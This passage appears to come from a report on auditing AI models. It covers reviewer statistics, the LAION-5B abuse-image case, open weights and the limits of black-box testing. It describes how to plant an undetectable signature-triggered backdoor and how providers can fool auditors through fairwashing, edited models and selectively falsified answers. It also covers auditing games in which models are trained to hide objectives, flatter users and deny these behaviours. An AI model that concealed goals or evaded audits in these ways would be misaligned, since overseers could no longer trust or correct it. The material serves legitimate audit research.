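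The result depends heavily on the word "independently", and on all 50 being able and willing to look.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance that someone finds the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty independent reviewers | 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ | 92% |
| Only five of them have the records they need | 1 − 0.95⁵ | 23% |
| Half the time, the fault is of a kind that none of them can see; otherwise each has a 10% chance | 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) | 50% |
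| Nobody looks | 1 − 0.95⁰ | 0% |

With the shared blind spot, the average reviewer still has a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, but adding more reviewers of the same kind can't raise the chance that at least one of them finds it above 50 per cent. Reviewers share a blind spot when they all learned the same methods, all test in English or all lack the same hospital records. Adding one person with different training or data can then improve the chance of finding the flaw more than adding another hundred similar reviewers.

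Even if reviewers have a 92 per cent chance of finding each fault, independently of the others, they have only about a 19 per cent chance of finding every fault in a model with 20, and one missed fault is enough for someone who wants to abuse the model.

The Heartbleed bug is the standard example of public code that people failed to check. OpenSSL is free software that millions of websites use to encrypt their traffic. In March 2012, a new version introduced a bug that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. Anyone could inspect the code, but the bug went unnoticed for two years until Neel Mehta of Google and a team at the security company Codenomicon found it in the spring of 2014. OpenSSL was then receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation had started a fund for similarly neglected software and planned to pay two full-time OpenSSL developers. The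 case does not refute Raymond, since outsiders did find the bug, but publishing the code had not been enough to get people to check it.

### The dispute over Google's breast-screening model

Medical research gives a clear test of the argument's step about replicating other people's work. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., *Nature*, 2020) reported that a Google system could predict breast cancer from mammograms, the X-rays used in screening, better than human experts. Compared with human readers, the system reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points on American data and 1.2 on British data.

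That October, *Nature* published an objection by Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. Google had withheld the system's training code because it depended on the company's internal tools and hardware, and Google's paper left out details that anyone would need to rebuild the system. For two of the system's three networks, the paper omitted the length of training and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. It also omitted the settings for random alterations to the training images, which can change a network's performance considerably.

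Haibe-Kains and colleagues answered the likely excuses for withholding code and data. Google could publish the code even if other laboratories could not run it, with small artificial examples to show how it handled data. If patients' images had to stay private, Google could release the model's predictions alongside the correct answers so that others could recheck the statistics. It could also let a few independent investigators see the data. Genetics researchers had shared sensitive data and complicated code for decades, under rules that the field enforced. Without such steps, they wrote, Google's paper amounted to the "promotion of a closed technology".

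McKinney's team conceded some of this in a reply in the same issue. They supplied the missing settings in an addendum and pointed out that any researcher could apply to use their British images, which came from a database that Google had helped to fund. The American images belonged to a hospital system that had agreed to share them only with a trusted partner. They said most of the code built on components Google had already published, and the rest mainly moved data around the company's computers. They refused to release the trained model. They argued that regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, so hospitals might misuse an unapproved copy, and nobody had settled who would be liable. They added that the weights might reveal something about the patients in the training data, and that companies need to earn money from medical technology to keep developing it.

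Publicity led to a fix, as the argument predicts, but the fix was of limited use to an auditor. Because of underspecification, another laboratory could follow Google's training procedure exactly and still get a network that behaved differently on a new scanner. To check Google's own network, an auditor had to run it on mammograms from women whose later health was known. That required the model, which Google kept private, more than the training code.

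The later tests had the company's cooperation. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an updated version on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services and followed the women's records for 39 months. The system caught 54.1 per cent of cancers, against 43.7 per cent for the first human reader, and wrongly flagged 5.7 per cent of women without cancer, against 4.8 per cent. The team then ran it at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. At two screening services it would have recalled 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women for further tests, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. The researchers had chosen the recall threshold using images from around 2016, and the women, machines or practices of 2023 were different enough that it no longer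 worked well. They reset it after about two weeks, and the rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

No outsider could have found that fault by reading the 2020 paper, however complete its methods section, because it appeared only when the system was used on new patients. The study weakens the claim that a company has to publish a model before anyone can test it seriously. But Google's staff helped to run the study, so it was not an audit in the sense used here.

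Other researchers have made outside testing easier by sharing the models. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) describes five open-source mammography models packaged so that a research group can run them all on its own images and get standard measures of performance. A hospital can use such a package without publishing any patient's X-rays.

Most medical AI research is still hard to repeat. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) found that only two of the nine studies it reviewed had shared their training and test data along with materials such as code. *Multimodal AI in high-grade serous ovarian cancer* (2026), a review of 31 studies, found that more researchers now share code but privacy rules still keep most from sharing data, which makes independent replication "virtually impossible". Both reviews are small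 and cover only cancer, but they suggest that publishing code without data does little for replication.

### Illegal images in a public dataset

LAION-5B was a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. LAION, a non-profit organisation, published it so that anyone could train or study image models. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, used parts of it. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse.

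Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of the internet. Child-protection organisations keep lists of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known abuse images, and a program can compare these with the images in a dataset. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that this let the researchers search without viewing the images. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, and a Canadian organisation confirmed them where it could. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images similar to the known ones, and found new cases for outside bodies to verify.

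The investigation identified 1,008 links, or about one in 5.8 million. Fifty people who each opened a thousand links at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding even one. The list had been public for over a year by then, and the discovery depended more on a specialist with the right tools than on the number of people who could download it. LAION's own filters had missed the links. According to 404 Media, public chats showed that the organisation's leaders had known such material might get in.

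LAION withdrew the dataset on the day of the report. According to LAION (2024), it then checked the dataset against more than 16 million fingerprints and web addresses from child-protection organisations, removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and published a cleaned version the following August. It also removed links, reported by Human Rights Watch, to private information about children. But people had already copied the original, and LAION could only urge them to delete it. The Stanford researchers observed that an open dataset is hard to clean up when no central authority holds the images.

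Outsiders could not have made this search in a closed dataset, or in the training data of open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma. LAION noted that the developers of those models had published the weights but withheld the data or the way they assembled it. A company can search its own data, however. In 2025 NCMEC received more than a million reports of suspected abuse material connected with AI, up from 67,000 the year before, and most came from Amazon. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) explains that Amazon had used the same fingerprint method to scan data it collected for training. Amazon says it removed the material before training any models. It set the scan to over-report, so many of the reports were false alarms.

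Amazon's scan is evidence that insiders can find such faults when they look, and can do so before training, when removal does most good. But Amazon gave NCMEC almost no information about where the images came from, saying it did not have any more. NCMEC called the reports "inactionable" because it could not trace the images or get them taken down. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, describes wondering for months what Amazon's enormous figure meant, because companies tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form for different reasons. By contrast, anyone could see which links LAION-5B contained and what had happened to them. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also say that they scan their training data, but the public cannot check how well they do it.

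### Publishing the weights

Kapoor and colleagues list five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones: more people can get them, users can retrain them, users can run them on their own computers, the developer cannot withdraw them, and the developer cannot see what people do with them. Much of this helps auditors. A hospital can test an open-weight model on real patient records without sending them to another company. Researchers can also recheck published findings about an open-weight model because the developer cannot withdraw it, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which nobody can then test. Access to a closed model can also end for political reasons. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the company suspended access for every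 customer. Any outside tests under way had to stop.

The same features help people who want to cause harm. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the comparison with open-source software does not hold for the most capable models. Programmers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software completely and deliver the fix through automatic updates. Faults in a large model are harder to trace, the fixes are seldom complete, and nobody can make users install them. A software update normally protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability the user had, so some users have a reason to refuse it.

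Cost does little to limit misuse. Seger and colleagues estimated that Llama 2, a large open-weight model of the time, cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train and a few cents at most to run on a 750-word prompt. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards costs far less than building the model. They accepted that the models of 2023 probably weren't capable of the most extreme harms, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, but expected that later models would be.

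Kapoor and colleagues reply that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people can already do with closed models or a web search. They reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most studies had not measured this. That is a fair criticism of the evidence in early 2024, but an unmeasured risk may still be large, and models have improved a great deal since. RUSI reports that some open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones on tests of hacking skill, though the closed models are still better at the hardest work.

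The two sides disagree less about auditing than about publishing models. Seger and colleagues want independent researchers and auditors to have privileged access to models that are too dangerous to release, which would provide much of the scrutiny without giving everyone the weights. They admit that such schemes have shortcomings. One is that somebody has to choose the reviewers, and a company may prefer friendly ones, who are also more likely to overlook the same problems it does.

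The danger of misuse is a serious objection to publishing the weights of a powerful chatbot, but it hardly applies to a sepsis score or a score that predicts reoffending, since neither can help anyone build a weapon. To justify keeping the weights secret, owners of risk scores have to rely on trade secrecy, privacy or the worry that people will game the score. Privacy is a good reason to withhold patient records, but a much weaker one for withholding a short list of weights.

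Publishing weights also does less for outside scrutiny than the word "open" suggests. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, found that companies often used the word more as an aspiration or a marketing term than as a technical description. The later version of that paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), objects that people apply ideas from free software to AI where they do not fit. A programmer with the source code of an ordinary program has nearly everything that went into it, while someone with a model's weights has only the result of training. Kapoor and colleagues, who are generally more favourable to open models, note that without the training data a researcher cannot tell, for example, whether a model copied a bias from its data or made it worse, or whether its high test score came from having seen the test questions in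 training.

The Open Source Initiative, which decides what counts as open-source software, published its first definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) describe it as requiring developers to provide the code, the weights and information about the data. Developers don't have to release the data itself, so a model could qualify even if outside researchers couldn't search its training images as Thiel searched LAION-5B.

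### Safe harbour and flaw reporting

Some proposals would help outside researchers without requiring a company to publish anything. Researchers usually test a closed chatbot through an ordinary account, and the terms of service often forbid necessary tests, such as trying to get past the safeguards. The company can close the account or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks companies to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who test a company's model in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend their accounts for doing so. The paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that a company could not simply exclude its critics.

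A second paper from Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), covers what researchers should do after finding a flaw. In software security, they normally tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept reports of other problems as well as security flaws, and a shared service that passes each report to everyone affected. Telling one company is often not enough, because a flaw in a model can reappear in every product that other firms have built on it.

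The LAION-5B case shows why people argue about the order of these steps. LAION complains that it learned of the Stanford findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. With earlier notice, it could have withdrawn the dataset before its contents became public knowledge. Stanford had meanwhile reported the links to the child-protection organisations, which could get the images themselves taken down. A coordinating service could have informed both LAION and these organisations. However, an organisation that is told privately first can stall, leaving the people who use its data or model uninformed.

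Companies have only partly adopted the 2024 proposal. OpenAI widened its legal safe harbour to cover some academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope of this protection unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. These promises remove a legal risk, but they don't give researchers who have only black-box access any further access to the models.

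## What can and cannot be shown by querying a model

Most outside researchers can only send a chatbot queries and read its answers. If the queries resemble real use and the company answers honestly, simple statistics gives fairly exact limits on what the answers can show. If either condition fails, even a very large test can mislead.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 randomly chosen questions and finds no dangerous answers. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the chatbot fails on a share *p* of questions, the chance of *n* good answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, the auditor finds the failure rate that would produce a clean result only 5 per cent of the time:

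(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 answers without a dangerous one, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. A chatbot that failed at that rate would give 100,000 dangerous answers in 100 million conversations of one question each.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this reasoning to defend safety tests as well as to criticise them. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, which takes 299 clean answers, but not 0.1 per cent, which takes 2,995. Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. After 520 clean answers, the lower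 rate is about 14 times as likely as the higher one. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the lower is only 1.3 times as likely. For failures rarer than about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean answers would not make the lower rate twice as likely. Kaur does not claim to know whether the worst failures, such as real help with a biological weapon, are that rare.

Skilled attacks can provide much more evidence than random prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack works 90 per cent of the time on an unsafe model and 10 per cent of the time on a safe one. A single failed attack then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. It would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much towards a failure rate of 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. But the auditor has to know how often the attack works on safe and unsafe models, which is hard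 for a new kind of fault.

Grey-box access can also make a small test more informative. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas may still have a small chance of explaining it each time it is asked. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used output probabilities to calculate this chance for individual prompts, including ones the model would nearly always refuse. The highest chance rose in a regular pattern as they added prompts, which let them forecast it for larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are rough, but an ordinary test of 900 prompts might have shown no failures.

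For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that a record with no failures limits the risk of a long series of actions only if the auditor has a model of how much harm failures cause.

### How many people a fairness test needs

Suppose a model flags 10 per cent of one group and 12 per cent of another. An auditor who draws people at random from each group will see the two rates vary by chance, and needs enough people to tell a real gap from this variation. The usual formula for the number in each group is

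*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist (the significance level) to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap (the power). With rates of 0.10 and 0.12, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 people per group.

| Flag rates in the two groups | People needed in each group |
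|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 |

An auditor with 200 people per group would miss the gap between 10 and 12 per cent about nine times in ten, so a report of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the model treats the groups equally. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. A company gains by keeping the auditor's sample small if the law presumes its model fair, but has a reason to hand over more records if the law presumes it unfair.

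Comparing a model's error rates between groups requires data on more people than comparing how often it flags each group. To tell a sensitivity of 60 per cent from one of 65 per cent, an auditor needs about 1,470 true cases in each group. In the Michigan table for Epic's second sepsis model, 41 patients in 1,000 had sepsis. At that rate, the auditor would need some 36,000 patients per group, as well as outcome data, which querying the model cannot supply.

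### When the test differs from real use

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. Adding queries does not correct an unrepresentative sample. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous advice only in Welsh will pass any number of tests in English.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers rarely test in snow and then sell to someone who lives where it always snows. If snow falls on one test drive in 10,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 test drives will include no snow, in which case a car that always crashes in snow would get the same results as a safe one. Any estimate of the risk based on those results must be badly wrong for one of the two cars. With these numbers, Srivastava's formula implies that no estimation method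 can guarantee an average error below about 23 percentage points.

An auditor who thinks of snow as a possible trigger can arrange to test in it. Srivastava proves a far smaller minimum error for auditors who choose their own queries, less than a hundredth of a percentage point in this example. The proof therefore poses a serious problem only when the auditor doesn't know what triggers the fault and has little chance of meeting it in tests. Srivastava also shows that an auditor who can detect the trigger inside the model needs a manageable number of samples. But that auditor may also draw samples from real use, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from white-box access.

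A model's real-world use also changes after release. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore propose auditing models through continuous statistical monitoring, which would estimate the risk that a model has broken a stated limit, such as one on unfairness. They acknowledge that the correct answers needed for this monitoring often arrive late or not at all.

### A fault that no efficient test can find

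A dishonest developer can build a hidden mechanism, or backdoor, into a model that auditors have practically no chance of finding, whatever queries they choose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor, and customers who pay the company learn how to alter a few digits in their applications so that the model always approves them.

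The construction uses digital signatures, which people normally use to prove who sent a message. A signature scheme has a private key, which creates a signature for a message, and a public key, which checks it. The company adds three steps to the model:

1. The model treats most of each application as a message and the last digits of some entries as a possible signature.
2. It uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid.
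3. If it is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company chose in advance. Otherwise, the original model decides as usual.

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so in practice the bank's tests never trigger the backdoor. If one in 2¹²⁸ possible signatures were valid, a bank that had tried a billion a second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding one. Choosing queries cleverly does not help, because any method of finding a query that triggers the backdoor could also be used to forge signatures.

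The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof also covers only efficient tests, whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. An auditor with unlimited time could try every possible application.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the signature check in this version, so an auditor with white-box access could notice it but still could not work out which applications trigger it. They also built a backdoor that is undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights and the training data. To plant it, the company follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. This result holds for certain small networks with a single hidden layer and assumes that particular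 mathematical problems, including some about grids of points called lattices, are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove it for networks like those in chatbots.

Not everyone who can interfere with a model can plant such a fault. An outsider might post poisoned examples on the web in the hope that a developer will train on them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence only the labels of training examples cannot create a fault of this kind. If the model can learn the trigger from the attacker's examples, a defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the model won't learn it. Experiments on four language models fitted this pattern. The defender still has to get examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part. The proof also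 does not cover an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers, and a company being audited usually controls both.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that such backdoors are possible but do not estimate how common they are. Accidental faults, such as the COVID-19 networks' reliance on text markers, are usually easier to find because nobody has hidden them behind a key. But an auditor who does not trust whoever trained a model cannot use clean answers alone to prove that it has no hidden fault. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the developer ran the training correctly. Adding random noise to each input can also disable a backdoor if the secret alterations that trigger it are small enough.

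### Companies that prepare for the audit

A company that knows which queries come from an auditor can deceive the auditor without any cryptography. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Japanese regulators searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up, which was cheaper than checking advertisers systematically. A later section covers chatbots that recognise tests without their developer's help.

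A company may be able to pass an audit by falsifying very few answers. Suppose an auditor queries a model about 400 people, 200 from each of two groups, and the difference in approval rates is one percentage point above the legal limit. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so the company needs to change only two. If one group had only 40 people, one changed answer would be enough, because it would move that group's rate by 2.5 points.

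The auditor can include some cases whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the service as an ordinary customer. With five such cases, and a one-in-five chance that the company recognises each as a check, the auditor would catch the two false answers only about 2 per cent of the time. Godinot and colleagues propose that the company first commit to answers for a much larger set of people. The auditor then reads a random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that conceals which entries someone has looked up. Because the company can't tell which answers the auditor reads, it has to falsify many more. In tests on data about credit, reoffending and hate speech, this often roughly doubled the calculated chance of catching the company. The calculation uses a number of false answers that would be enough to pass the audit, but a company might need fewer,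 so the real improvement could be smaller.

Auditors can also compare a model's answers with data on the right answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove that this fails if the company knows the data, because it can then choose answers that look both accurate and fair. Using data the company doesn't know helps, but often not enough. In their experiments with employment records and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the audit grew to 5,000 cases, the gap the company could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four settings, where the model judged whether a person was smiling, a task easy enough for wrong answers to stand out. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) similarly concludes that a company with a large, flexible model can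 always game a black-box audit while losing little accuracy, and that regulators should have more than black-box access.

A company can cheat even if it gives auditors and customers the same answers, because many different models fit the same data about equally well. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do so. One is to edit a trained model to reverse a single person's decision. If the model has enough adjustable numbers, the company can find changes that shift this person's score but cancel out for everyone else in the test data. On four standard datasets about credit, income and rearrest, this method could reverse the decision for all but one of the people considered, while the model's measured error stayed within 1 per cent of the best model's. The other way is to train many reasonable models and keep whichever gives the preferred answer.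 This changes fewer decisions but is harder to expose.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Hand-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Not caught | Not caught |
| The above and black-box access | Not caught | Not caught |
| The above, training data and code | Caught | Not caught |
| The above and a plan for choosing the model, registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

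An auditor could learn the decision by querying the model, but would need outside-the-box access to learn that someone had engineered it. Chou and colleagues also used both tricks on a model that estimates how climate change affects wildfires in California, and reversed the estimated effect. Such estimates can serve as evidence in lawsuits against companies that emit carbon.

Companies can mislead auditors with explanations, too. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses that word for creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. It presents a program that searches for short sets of rules that imitate an unfair model closely but look much fairer. A company could then keep using the unfair model and show the rules to anyone who asks how it works. Trying the rules on new people may not expose them, because *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji,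 Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that they can also match the model's decisions for people outside the group they were built to explain. As with the classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP, a table of the model's real decisions would still reveal the gap between groups.

### The dispute between Casper and O'Neil

Casper and colleagues make five objections to audits that rely on black-box access. Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor and founder of the consultancy ORCAA, answered each of them in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe.

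Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can try every input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and will miss unusual failures. O'Neil replies that practising auditors don't need to guess, because they use all the historical data they can get and check how a system treated real people. This answers the objection for a lender with years of decisions on file, but not for a chatbot that nobody has used yet or an attack that nobody has tried. The historical records also come from the company, sometimes because a regulator insists. This report counts such records as outside-the-box access, so the audits O'Neil defends rely on more than queries.

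Queries cannot test a chatbot's components separately. If a filter blocks dangerous answers, for example, queries don't show whether the model behind it is safe. O'Neil accepts this but says an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave others to find the fault. That is enough for a lending decision, but a chatbot's auditor may need to know what would happen if someone got past the filter.

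A model can pass a test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a company that knows the test can adjust the model's answers. O'Neil does not mind what the reasoning looks like if the model consistently passes a well-designed set of tests, but this position depends on the company answering honestly. Past decisions are safer evidence than live answers because the company usually made them before it knew about the audit, though it may still supply faulty records. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that researchers found inconsistencies in data that Meta had provided for academic study.

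The two sides largely agree that explanations of algorithms are unreliable. O'Neil calls them "almost always nonsense" and would rather test for harm. Casper and colleagues want white-box access partly to produce better explanations, but the tests of saliency maps showed that explanations that use a network's weights also have serious weaknesses.

Casper and colleagues say that an auditor who has only found bad answers can suggest little beyond training the model on those answers, which may leave the underlying fault in place. O'Neil considers repair an engineer's job and warns that auditors who also sold repairs would have an incentive to find problems they could fix. That is a good reason to separate the two jobs, but engineers will still need more than a list of bad answers to make the repairs.

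O'Neil's post does not address the best part of Casper and colleagues' case, which is what auditors can do with more access. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. Some of the most effective attacks on closed chatbots were first developed this way on open-weight models. White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only try many conversations and report finding no pandering. With the activations, the auditor can check whether they encode the user's politics. If they don't, the chatbot is unlikely to pander.

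Casper and colleagues also point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions. Even the rule of three assumes random sampling from real use. White-box access does not yet provide guarantees either. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to analyse large models thoroughly, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some faults can stay hidden even from an auditor who has the weights.

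O'Neil is right that an auditor can measure a known harm in a known population without seeing inside the model. To find out whether a hospital's model misses more sick patients in one group than another, an auditor needs the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, and the weights would add little. But black-box access is not enough to rule out an unknown harm, such as a hidden backdoor or a dangerous ability that no user has yet drawn out, and Casper and colleagues are right about this. No past records exist for such a harm, and if it is rare, a test that finds nothing is weak evidence against it. More access gives the auditor more ways to search, though experiments are needed to show how much more auditors find with it. When the harm is known but the population is new, as with Google's breast-screening model in London, an auditor may need fresh data more than anything else.

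## Controlled experiments on whether access and explanations help people find faults

Casper and O'Neil disagree about how much an auditor gains by seeing inside a model. An auditing game can measure this gain. One group trains a model to have a particular fault, and a second group with a chosen kind of access looks for it. The organisers know the right answer, which nobody does in a real audit. In experiments on explanations, researchers likewise show people a model with known errors and record whether an explanation helps them notice those errors.

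### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate program that scores replies, and a chatbot can learn to seek high scores instead of serving the user. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do this and to conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). One successful method used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a model's activations into features that people can label. The labels of the active features pointed to the objective (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, *The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026).

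The game shows that people can find a hidden objective without knowing in advance what it is. It is much weaker evidence about which kind of access they need, because only one team had to work without the weights and the training data. Even if access made no difference, there would have been a one in four chance that the one team to fail was this one. Its single failure is also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as high as 95 per cent for teams with its level of access. To compare kinds of access properly, the organisers would have needed many teams with each kind, and no team could have played the same game twice, because its members would already know the answer.

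Researchers can repeat an auditing game as often as they like when the players are AI agents. Anthropic built several such agents, and its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of them, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models.

### Many behaviours and many tools

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach by planting 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Some copies flatter their users, some quietly favour Russian interests when discussing policy, and some invent citations when asked for sources on AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with invented documents that described it or with sample conversations that displayed it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using two methods, one more effective than the other. This produced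 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
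| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

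In text completion, the model continues a plain document instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Used alone, none of these tools improved on ordinary chat. They worked much better when a second model wrote a wide range of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

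No white-box tool did as well overall as these three. Five white-box tools together raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the less effective training against admitting it. On models with the more effective training, the same tools lowered success by three to four percentage points. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than about two points.

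In some individual results, looking inside the model worked better than chatting with it. One of the easier models had a bias against AI regulation that appeared only in discussions of specific laws. The agent found this bias in one run out of 16 by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It also found the bias in 15 runs with prefilling and in 15 with text completion with a helper. None of the white-box tools helped to find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. User sampling with a helper, in which the model writes the user's messages, revealed it in 15 runs out of 16 on one model and 14 on another. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

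Extra information can make an auditor worse. Honesty steering adds a pattern to a model's activations that is meant to make it more truthful, but steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. In other runs, the agent ignored a useful tool or misread good evidence. For example, the Petri summaries plainly described one model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent attributed this to flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A stronger agent might close some of it, so the low scores of the white-box tools partly reflect the auditor that used them.

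The black-box tools were successful, but an ordinary chatbot account does not give a user all of them. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes continuing a half-written user message as "non-standard", even though it involves only text in and text out. An outside researcher may therefore need the company's help, or an open-weight model, to use the best querying methods in AuditBench.

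### When seeing inside helped

Cywiński and colleagues ran a similar comparison with models that each had a secret. One model gave hints about a hidden word, a second followed a coded instruction in its prompt, and a third gave advice suited to a man or a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. The researchers used small language models to try to guess the secrets. Prefilling was among the best methods for all three kinds of secret. White-box tools also consistently raised the success rate, but by less.

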